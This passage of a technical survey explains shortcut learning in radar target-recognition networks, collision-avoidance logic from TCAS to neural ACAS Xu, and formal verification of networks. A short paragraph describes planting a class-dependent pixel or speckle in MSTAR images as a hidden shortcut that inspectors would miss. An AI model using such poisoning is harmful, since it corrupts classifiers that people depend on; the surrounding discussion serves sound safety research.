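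The network had not trained on images with black patches, which may account for part of each drop. Hiding one region at a time also misses some of the effects that regions have in combination. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, therefore measured the contributions of vehicle, shadow and clutter with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, the explanation method that researchers compared with readable models, is also based on Shapley values.

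The team replaced every combination of the three regions with faint random noise and recorded the network's score for the correct vehicle each time. A region's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score, over all six orders in which the regions could be revealed. If v is the score for the visible regions, and C, T and S stand for clutter, target vehicle and shadow, the value for clutter is

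⅓[v(C) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(T,C) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(S,C) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(T,S,C) − v(T,S)]

Suppose clutter raises the score from 0 to 3 by itself, from 4 to 9 when only the vehicle is visible, from 1 to 4 when only the shadow is visible, and from 6 to 12 when both are. Clutter's Shapley value is then 1 + 0.83 + 0.5 + 2 = 4.33, or 36 per cent of the total score of 12.

Li and colleagues applied this to eight networks, four of which appear here:

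| Network | Weights (millions) | Clutter | Vehicle | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

Of the eight networks, ConvNeXt-Tiny had the highest test accuracy and the largest share of credit for clutter. Someone choosing by test accuracy would therefore have picked the network that relied most on the ground. The exact shares depend on what replaces the hidden regions, so the comparison between networks is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

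The networks relied on clutter partly because of its brightness. In MSTAR, the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the clutter's varies by vehicle type, and follows the same pattern in the training and test images. Li and colleagues removed this clue by rescaling the clutter in each image so that the vehicle was brighter by a random factor of about 3.5 to 5. The networks then relied less on clutter, but the larger ones still used its texture, which rescaling doesn't change.

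Someone could also add a shortcut deliberately. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes two ways to do this in MSTAR: changing one background pixel to match the vehicle's class, and adding background speckle that depends on the class. The changed pixel blends into the clutter, so a person checking the images would be unlikely to notice it.

### Newer data and harder tests

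The most direct remedy is a dataset that covers more settings. Liu and colleagues spent nearly two years building ATRNet-STAR, which contains 194,324 radar images of 40 civilian vehicles in five settings: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. They placed the vehicles off-centre and sometimes partly behind trees or buildings. When training and test images came from the same settings, the best network reached 96.4 per cent accuracy.

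They also trained networks on the two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on vehicles in the other three. On ordinary brightness images, accuracy ranged from 12.9 to 33.6 per cent. The network that had scored 96.4 per cent in the easier test scored 19.5 per cent. The best result came from a network that had also learned to separate the vehicle from its background and had scored only 89.1 per cent in the easier test.

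Shaya examined how much the background contributed to these results by training networks on images with either the vehicle or most of its surroundings blacked out. Since the training and test images had the same kind of mask, the black areas were no surprise to the network. The table gives the percentage of test images it classified correctly:

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle hidden | Surroundings hidden | Guessing |
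|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, same settings | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new settings | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

The network scored 73.3 per cent on MSTAR when it was given only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide around the edge of the image. This shows that the vehicle can be identified from the ground, but not that a network trained on whole images uses that information. The last row is better evidence that it does, because in new settings the network scored 8 points higher when most of the surroundings were hidden, so they must have been causing errors.

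Even so, hiding the surroundings recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. One reason may be that much of the ground was still visible. The unmasked square was 80 pixels wide and the typical box around a vehicle was 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the square lay outside the box. The vehicles also look different in the new settings. Liu and colleagues point out that buildings and trees can hide parts of a vehicle or add their own echoes.

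Another possible remedy is to train a network on many radar images before it learns the particular task. SARATR-X, a network initially trained on about 180,000 images, was as accurate as Shaya's first network on whole MSTAR images. With the vehicle hidden, however, it scored 79.2 per cent, compared with 73.3 for that network, and it scored only 16.8 per cent on whole images in ATRNet-STAR's new settings. SARATR-X initially learned to fill in hidden parts of images, which may have taught it a lot about the texture of the ground, though Shaya did not test this explanation.

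These experiments need only two extra training runs, and Shaya recommends publishing their results beside every accuracy figure. Other ideas include pasting vehicles onto different backgrounds and penalising a network for attending to areas outside the vehicle's box. Shaya leaves it to later work to measure which of these works best when the setting changes.

### Wrong at 90 per cent confidence

A change of viewing angle can be as damaging as a change of ground. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in December 2021. The program had learned from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. On data from another sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right "maybe about 25 percent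 of the time", although its confidence was 90 per cent.

Confidence of this kind can mislead because a classifier usually computes it by converting the scores for the known classes into percentages that add up to 100. If three classes score 4, 1 and 0, the standard formula gives the first one 94 per cent. The formula compares the scores only with one another, so it can produce a high figure for an image unlike anything in the training data.

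Simpson gave only rough figures, but Shaya found a similar pattern in experiments on ATRNet-STAR. Networks trained at one or more viewing angles averaged 57 per cent accuracy when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30° and 26 per cent at 45°. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a physical reason is that even a fairly small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes.

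Adding reference images from a new angle for only some vehicles reduced accuracy on the others. Shaya trained networks on 40 vehicles viewed at 15° and tested them at 60°. When none of the vehicles had training images at 60°, accuracy was 22.4 per cent. When 30 of them did, accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0 per cent, and the network misidentified nearly 90 per cent of the images of those ten as one of the 30. It had apparently learned to associate the 60° angle with the 30 vehicles. Its accuracy on those 30 was 68.6 per cent, so its users might not have suspected a problem.

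Shaya proposes a written rule as a safeguard. The viewing angle is always known, so a computer can calculate the gap between it and the nearest training angle for each type of vehicle, and pass the image to a human analyst if the gap is large. In the Air Force test, such a rule would have flagged the images from the second sensor. Its value would depend on whether the analyst had enough time and information to disagree with the machine. The Patriot crew did not have enough of either, because they had a minute to decide and no direct link to headquarters.

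## Aircraft collision avoidance as written logic, computed table and neural network

Airline pilots on course for a collision have less than a minute to react, and an onboard computer advises them whether to climb or descend. The decision rule behind this advice has taken three forms. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), in use worldwide, follows logic that people wrote. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table that a computer calculated. Researchers have since trained neural networks to reproduce such tables in less memory.

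### Written logic and the Überlingen collision

TCAS II sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and works out their distance, direction and altitude from the replies. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how the software then chooses between a climb and a descent. It extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate how soon the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be at that point. If both the time and the distance are small, it calculates the effect of a climb and of a descent, assuming the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond and then accelerates at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest climb or descent that gives enough.

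Suppose both aircraft are flying level, the other one is 200 feet higher, and they will be closest in 25 seconds. After the 5-second delay, the aircraft needs about 3 seconds to reach a standard rate of 1,500 feet per minute, and it climbs or descends about 460 feet by the time they are closest. Climbing would put it 260 feet above the other aircraft and descending would put it 660 feet below. The software advises a descent because that leaves more separation, and an engineer can check each step by hand.

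The full logic is much harder to follow, because engineers added many special rules and settings to allow for sensor errors, differences between pilots and encounters with several aircraft. A gap in those rules contributed to a collision that killed 71 people over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002. TCAS II advised the crew of a Tupolev 154 to climb and the crew of a Boeing 757 to descend. An air traffic controller who did not know about the advisories told the Tupolev crew to descend, and they did.

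Kochenderfer and colleagues write that the aircraft would have missed each other if TCAS had switched the Boeing's advisory to a climb. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, explains why it did not. Version 7.0 of the software could reverse an advisory, but not when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. Version 7.1, whose standard appeared in 2008, detects this situation but allows the reversal only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 seconds remain. The guide explains that pilots need time to comply with the first advisory and that a reversal in the last 4 seconds would probably come too late.

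Engineers could therefore find the gap in the written logic and close it with another written rule. But each added rule makes the logic more complicated, and *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes the logic as difficult to modify. TCAS II also alerts pilots too often. About half the advisories recorded in the United States over several years involved aircraft passing safely in good visibility, 500 feet apart vertically.

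### How a computer fills the table

For ACAS X, engineers write a model of how encounters unfold and a list of penalties, rather than rules for what to advise. The penalty is large for a near collision and small for an advisory, and there are others for reversing or strengthening an advisory. Together they form a Markov decision process, which gives, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state and the penalty for reaching it. Dynamic programming then finds the action with the lowest expected penalty in each state, working backwards from the moment of the possible collision.

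A toy version needs only three states: two aircraft can be at the same height, one level apart or two levels apart. They will pass each other after two time steps, and if they are then at the same height, they collide, at a cost of 1,000. At each step, the system can wait, which costs nothing, or alert the pilot, which costs 10. The engineers supply these probabilities:

| State now | Next state if the system waits | Next state if it alerts |
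|---|---|---|
| Same height | 80% same height, 20% one level apart | 10% same height, 90% one level apart |
| One level apart | 10% same height, 80% one level, 10% two levels | 10% one level, 90% two levels |
| Two levels apart | 10% one level, 90% two levels | 100% two levels |

The computer begins with the last step. If the aircraft are at the same height, waiting has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 and alerting has one of 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 110, so the table entry is "alert". If they are one level apart, the expected penalty is 100 for waiting and 10 for alerting, so the entry is again "alert". If they are two levels apart, waiting has no penalty, so the entry is "wait".

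It then moves back one step and uses those results as the costs of the next states. For aircraft one level apart with two steps left:

- Wait: 0.1 × 110 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 19
- Alert: 10 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 11

The same calculation for the other two states completes the table, shown here with the expected cost of each entry:

| State | Two steps left | One step left |
|---|---|---|
| Same height | Alert (30) | Alert (110) |
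| One level apart | Alert (11) | Alert (10) |
| Two levels apart | Wait (1) | Wait (0) |

If pilots complain about needless alerts, the engineers might raise the penalty for an alert to 60. Five of the six entries stay the same, but the entry for one level apart with two steps left changes to "wait", because waiting now has an expected penalty of 64 and alerting has one of 66. Starting from that state, the pilot gets 0.9 alerts on average instead of 1.1, and the probability of a collision rises from zero to 1 per cent. That risk results from the ratio between the alert and collision penalties rather than from a rule anyone wrote, and the engineers might not notice it unless they simulated the new table.

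The real calculation works the same way but is much larger. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe a model with up to 10 million states, which an ordinary computer solved in about 10 minutes, producing a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the sensors can only estimate where the other aircraft is, so once a second the system looks up the possible states in the table and weights the results by how likely each state is.

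People also adjusted the costs and the model over six rounds of review, in which experts examined simulated encounters and asked for changes. Compared with TCAS in simulation, the tuned system had a 47 per cent lower risk of near collision and gave 40 per cent fewer alerts. On approaches to parallel runways, however, it gave 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of more than a third, because the model did not explicitly include such approaches. Leaving a situation out of the model can be as harmful as leaving out a rule, and it is harder to detect in the finished table.

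A person can look up any entry and redo the calculation that showed it had the lowest cost. No one can read millions of entries, so engineers plot slices of the table. In one simplified example, the best action for two level aircraft at nearly the same height was to delay the alert until it became clearer which would end up higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The same plot had no alerts in the last 5 seconds because the simplified model assumed that pilots always take exactly 5 seconds to respond, which meant a later alert could not help. Someone unaware of that assumption might take the missing alerts for a dangerous mistake.

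### Compressing the table into networks

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also advise turns, which makes its table much larger. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) uses a table in which each state combines seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory. The table scores five options for each state, and the system chooses the one with the highest score. The options are a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

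The table holds 600 million scores for 120 million states. It takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers reduced the original table by a factor of 180. It would have to shrink to about 120 megabytes to fit on older certified aircraft computers. Newer computers have enough memory, but certifying them is slow and expensive.

The researchers tried simpler methods first. A linear model's typical error was about as large as the spread of the scores, so it was little better than always guessing the average. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6 per cent of states. A single neural network with about 600,000 weights disagreed with the table in only 2 per cent of states and took up 2.4 megabytes, but it took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer.

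To make it faster, the team divided the work among 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the loss of vertical separation. Each network has six layers of 45 units and about 11,000 weights. Since only one has to run for any state, the networks were slightly faster than the table.

Training needed an unusual loss function because the usual one, squared error, doesn't measure whether the network picks the same action as the table. Suppose the table scores a weak left turn at −10.0 and a weak right turn at −10.2, so left is better. One network predicts −10.15 for left and −10.05 for right, and another predicts −9.85 for left and −10.35 for right. All four predictions are off by 0.15, so squared error rates the two networks equally, even though the first would turn the aircraft right.

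Julian and colleagues therefore increased the penalty for scoring the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. They made the increase for the best advisory four times as large, because each state has one best advisory and four others. With multipliers of 8 and 2, for example, the first network's loss is five times the second's. The new penalties raised the share of turn advisories that matched the table from 72–74 per cent to 90–94 per cent.

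Designers tune ACAS Xu with written adjustments that the system applies to the scores in flight, such as one that discourages it from ending a strong turn too early. As a side effect, the new loss widened the gap between the best and second-best scores, so these adjustments no longer changed the networks' advice as much as they changed the table's. The team fixed this by applying the adjustments during training, before deciding which advisory counted as best.

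Another written rule penalises "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are still due to pass within 4,000 feet of each other after an alert. This creates a sudden jump in the scores, which a network reproduces badly because its output changes continuously. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output with a formula. Each change brought the networks closer to the table's behaviour in 10 million simulated encounters:

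| System | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Probability of an alert | Probability of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| First 45 networks | 1.85 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| With the penalty added afterwards | 1.56 | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| With adjustments included in training | 1.45 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The final networks had slightly fewer near collisions than the table, but only by about 21 in 10 million encounters if all encounters count equally, which could be chance. Julian and colleagues suggest that the difference could be real because a network fills the gaps between stored states smoothly, whereas the table uses the scores of the nearest stored state, so its advice changes in jumps. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near collision.

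Compressing the table into a neural network removed most of its remaining readability. An engineer can correct one table entry without affecting the rest, but changing one network weight can affect the advice in many unrelated situations. Removing a network's smallest weights to speed it up changed the advisories in scattered places throughout the plots.

Unlike the pneumonia network and the railway obstacle detector, however, these networks can be compared with a complete list of intended outputs, at least for the stored states. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, point out that good results in simulation are not enough, because simulations cover only a finite number of encounters. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations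 of Safe Regions*, found thousands of cases of unsafe advice from networks trained on a simplified collision-avoidance table.

### Which versions authorities have accepted

The standards that authorities have adopted use tables. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, has had an industry standard since 2018, and ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* added it to the international rules for civil aviation from 3 November 2022. In Europe, *Opinion No 03/2024* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed letting airlines use it voluntarily in place of TCAS II. The approval took effect in March 2025, according to EUROCONTROL. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, written for EASA, compared an updated version of ACAS Xa with TCAS II in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours.

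ACAS Xu has had a standard since December 2020, but Europe had not approved it for use by April 2025. No authority appears to have approved a neural-network version of any ACAS X system. Werner, Christensen and colleagues wrote in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (February 2026) that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems.

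Authorities have therefore accepted a rule that no one can read in full. But the rule is a fixed table of numbers, so every manufacturer can install the same one. An inspector can compare an installed table with the standard entry by entry, without judging whether a training process worked.

### A network with a table of its errors

A system can keep that kind of comparison and still use a network. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) train a network and then run it on every state in the original table. Whenever its advice is wrong, they store that state and the correct advisory in a small table. In flight, the system checks the small table first and uses the network only if the state isn't there.

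The team trained and tested the networks on the same complete set of states because the networks had to memorise a known table, not generalise. A less accurate network makes the combined system larger but no less correct, because the small table has to store more errors. The team argues that this approach would satisfy several of the objectives EASA has proposed for learned systems.

Christensen and colleagues tried the method on two simplified, open-source systems based on early versions of ACAS X. One advises turns and the other advises climbs and descents:

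| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Size of each network | 3 layers of 100 units | 5 layers of 100 units |
| States in the original tables | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the stored errors | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

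A MiB is slightly more than a million bytes, and a GiB is 1,024 MiB. The vertical networks make about 800,000 errors, and storing each one in the small table takes about 280 bytes, so the table takes up almost all the memory.

The team compares these totals with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table needs, a reduction of about 860 times for the horizontal system and 18 times for the vertical one. These figures overstate the reduction because the networks replace much smaller tables. The horizontal system, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. At four bytes per score, the simplified tables would take up about 41 MiB for the horizontal system and 1.2 GiB for the vertical one, so the networks reduce storage roughly ninefold and sixfold.

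The new networks only have to pick the best advisory, not reproduce all the scores, so a plain list of the best advisory for each state could do the same job. At one byte per state, the list would need about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, in each case less than the Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage could shrink the vertical Safety Net to 20 MiB, less than the list. They expect a full ACAS X system to be considerably larger than these two, and whether the method is worthwhile there depends on how many errors the networks make.

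Dropping the scores also removes a way to allow for sensor error. The ACAS Xu system that Julian and colleagues compressed averages the scores over several possible positions of the other aircraft, which it could not do with a network that outputs only the winning advisory.

The guarantee of correct advice also applies only to the states in the table, which form a grid. The system rounds each real situation to the nearest grid point before choosing an advisory. The horizontal grid has 41 values for the other aircraft's direction, which are 9° apart if evenly spaced. An aircraft 4° to the left and one 4° to the right would both count as straight ahead, although at a distance of 20,000 feet they would be about 2,800 feet apart. The system would use the table's advice for an aircraft straight ahead in both cases, and the check doesn't show that this advice is right for either.

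Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) described an earlier version in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They divided the space of possible situations into boxes with table entries at their corners. For each box, they used verification software to try to prove that the network could give only the advisories found at its corners, anywhere in the box. If the proof failed, they stored the box and used the table's advice there. When every corner has the same advisory, as in about 87 per cent of the boxes, this guarantees that advisory throughout the box. When the corners differ, the guarantee is looser because the network may give any of their advisories.

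Checking regions takes much more computation than checking points. The hardest proofs took between two and three days for each network design. They covered only 304,000 of the roughly 36.8 billion boxes in the full space, with the speed of each aircraft fixed and no vertical separation. Christensen and colleagues checked only points, so they could cover all 38.6 million states of their two simplified systems without a proof tool. They leave the spaces between the points to future work.

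## What has been proved about the collision-avoidance networks

Formal verification can also cover the inputs that lie between a table's grid points. A verification query specifies a set X of inputs and a set Y of safe outputs, and asks whether

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

where f is the function the network computes. A verifier, the program that answers the query, usually searches for the opposite: an input in X whose output is outside Y. If it finds such a counterexample, anyone can confirm it by running the network. If it can show that there is none, the property holds throughout X.

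Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for an early set of 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have been a standard test case ever since. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It takes five inputs and gives a score to each of the five advisories, and in these networks the lowest score wins. The third property is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network never advises "clear of conflict". In symbols, X contains every input with

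- 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, where ρ is the distance in feet
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, where θ is the direction of the other aircraft in radians (about 3.4° to either side)
- ψ ≥ 3.10, where ψ is the angle between the two headings (at least 177.6°, so nearly opposite)
- v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, the two speeds in feet per second

and Y contains every output in which some other advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict".

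Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they tried, but the result is modest. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second, and it would be too late to turn away. The proof rules out an absurd answer in that situation without showing that the networks prevent collisions.

### Why a proof can need so many cases

ReLU units are what make these queries hard. Take a network with two of them, whose inputs x₁ and x₂ are between 0 and 1:

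y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The method that needs the least computation calculates a range for each quantity separately. The difference x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs at most 1, as does the second. This only shows that y is at most 2, which isn't enough. The two ReLUs can't both output 1, because the input of one is minus the input of the other, but calculating the ranges separately ignores this relationship.

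Splitting the problem into two cases recovers the bound y ≤ 1. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU outputs 0 and y is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU outputs 0 and y is x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The property therefore holds.

Once a verifier has fixed every ReLU as on or off, the network is a linear function, which standard methods can bound quickly. But each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs can have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that checked a trillion cases per second would need more than 10⁷⁰ years to check them all.

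The proof that verification is NP-complete, also by Katz and colleagues, turns a well-known NP-complete puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If at least one of the three parts is true, they add up to 1 or more, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause gets a 1. If none is true, the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause gets a 0. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, so asking whether its output can equal the number of clauses is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. (Some extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

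### How Reluplex avoids most of the cases

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, allows their values to violate the ReLU function temporarily, and corrects the violations one at a time.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They ask whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0, so the output is too low. It raises the output to 0.5 and, to keep the sum correct, raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5 as well. A ReLU with an input of 0 can't output 0.5, so Reluplex raises that input to 0.5, which makes x 0.5 too. The second ReLU's input becomes −0.5, so its output of 0 is already correct. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution, and Reluplex found it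 without splitting any ReLU into cases.

It splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Along the way it keeps narrowing the range of each variable, which can show that a ReLU is always on or always off in X. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10 per cent of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. These are the results for the ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
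|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower aircraft: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Aircraft ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower aircraft ahead, flying away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
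| 5. Aircraft close by on the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Aircraft far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | False | 11 |
| 9. Aircraft close by after a weak right: strong left turn | 1 | Proved | 28 |
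| 10. Distant aircraft: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The hours exclude the runs that gave no answer. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the fault was in the property. Katz and colleagues later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat the previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8 showed a real disagreement between the network and the table. This disagreement had also appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network.

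Reluplex was a large advance over existing solvers, even if it looks slow. In a test on eight simpler problems about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per problem, Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. The best of five existing solvers solved three.

### Sloping bounds

Later verifiers became much faster by bounding each ReLU with sloping lines instead of a fixed range. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe the version behind α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier in recent years. If a ReLU's input z can be anywhere from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, then

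αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. In the first example, l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. The two ReLUs have inputs z and −z, and their upper lines add up to (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2, which is always 1. The z cancels out, so the sloping lines give the true bound without any case split.

They don't always. In the network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the true maximum is also 1, but the upper lines add up to x₁ + 0.5, which can reach 1.5. To prove that y never exceeds 1.2, a verifier has to branch:

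- **First ReLU off:** y is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which never exceeds 1, so this case is finished.
- **First ReLU on:** y is at most (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, so the verifier splits the second ReLU too.
- **Both on:** y is 2x₁ − 1, which never exceeds 1.
- **First on, second off:** y is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which never exceeds 1.

This method, called branch and bound, needed three cases instead of four because the first case didn't require a second split. In a network with hundreds of ReLUs, finishing a branch early can avoid an enormous number of cases.

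Each branch also brings a new condition, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, which earlier methods of this fast kind couldn't use. Wang and colleagues add the condition to the bound with a multiplier, β. Suppose the verifier needs an upper bound on x₂ − x₁ and knows that x₁ − x₂ is at least 0. For any β of 0 or more,

x₂ − x₁ ≤ x₂ − x₁ + β(x₁ − x₂)

because the added part can't be negative. With β = 0, the right-hand side can reach 1. With β = 1, it is always 0, so the verifier learns that the second ReLU in the first example must be off. Every permitted value of α and β gives a valid bound, so the program can adjust them in small steps and stop at any time without risking a false proof. The arithmetic resembles that of training a network, and graphics processors do it well. Wang and colleagues report speeds up to a thousand times those of branch and bound with conventional linear solvers.

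### What verifiers could settle in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the results for 13 verifiers. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second with 3,108.

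Testing the first four ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each gives 186 instances. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. They proved that the property held in 139 instances and found counterexamples in the other 47. PyRAT needed less than three seconds per network on property 1, whereas Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the networks it finished. Better hardware accounts for part of that difference.

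Other benchmarks remain harder. These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of them:

| Benchmark | Weights | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
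| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The percentages depend heavily on how the designers chose the instances. For CIFAR-100, for example, they removed the images that a simple method could already verify.

A network's size alone doesn't determine what can be proved about it. α,β-CROWN settled every instance for VGG-16, some of which change only a single pixel, but left more than a third of the transformer instances unsolved, although those networks have about 2,000 times fewer weights. Transformers are harder because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines bound such products poorly. The benchmark's designers had already simplified the transformers to two or three layers, and the resulting networks classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. Full-size transformers, including large language models with billions of weights, are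 far beyond anything in the competition. For the traffic-sign networks, which round most of their weights to +1 or −1, the verifiers found counterexamples but no proofs.

One verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while the next best reported 123. ACT's result deserves caution because the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with counterexamples, so a verifier that wrongly declared everything safe would have looked good. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

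### Checking trees instead

Verifying a single decision tree doesn't require these methods. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, such as "speed of at least 25 m/s and distance of at least 77 metres", and gives the same output throughout the box. A program can go through the leaves, skip any whose box doesn't overlap X and check the output of the rest, which takes time proportional to the number of leaves.

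The twelve-leaf braking tree should brake whenever the written rule would. Only its six "don't brake" leaves can violate this property, and all six do at their worst point, which is the highest speed at the shortest distance. An engineer can repair the tree by raising its thresholds to 5, 14, 27, 44, 65 and 90 metres. The repaired tree passes the same check but brakes earlier than necessary, by 25 metres at 25 m/s.

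A random forest loses this advantage because its trees vote, and it can be as hard to verify as a network. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in 2016 that finding an input for which an ensemble of trees gives a chosen answer is NP-complete. This is plausible because a forest can encode a 3-SAT puzzle. One small tree can check one clause by testing its three letters in turn, and a forest with one such tree per clause can vote "true" unanimously only if the puzzle has a solution.

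Because single trees are easy to check, one could train a network and then fit a tree to its decisions. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published a method for this, called VIPER, in 2018. A tree fitted only to the network's recorded decisions performs badly, because its mistakes lead it into situations that the network never encountered. VIPER therefore lets the tree act, records the situations it reaches, adds the network's choice in each one to the data, and fits a new tree. It also gives more weight to situations where a mistake could be serious. The weight is the difference between the network's values for the best and worst actions, so values of 10 and 9 give a weight of 1, while values of 10 and −50 give a weight of 60.

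On small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, VIPER's trees did as well as the networks. For a simplified version of the video game Pong, the researchers could check the tree together with the ball's movement. They found a case in which the paddle missed, fixed the tree and then proved that the corrected tree would never lose.

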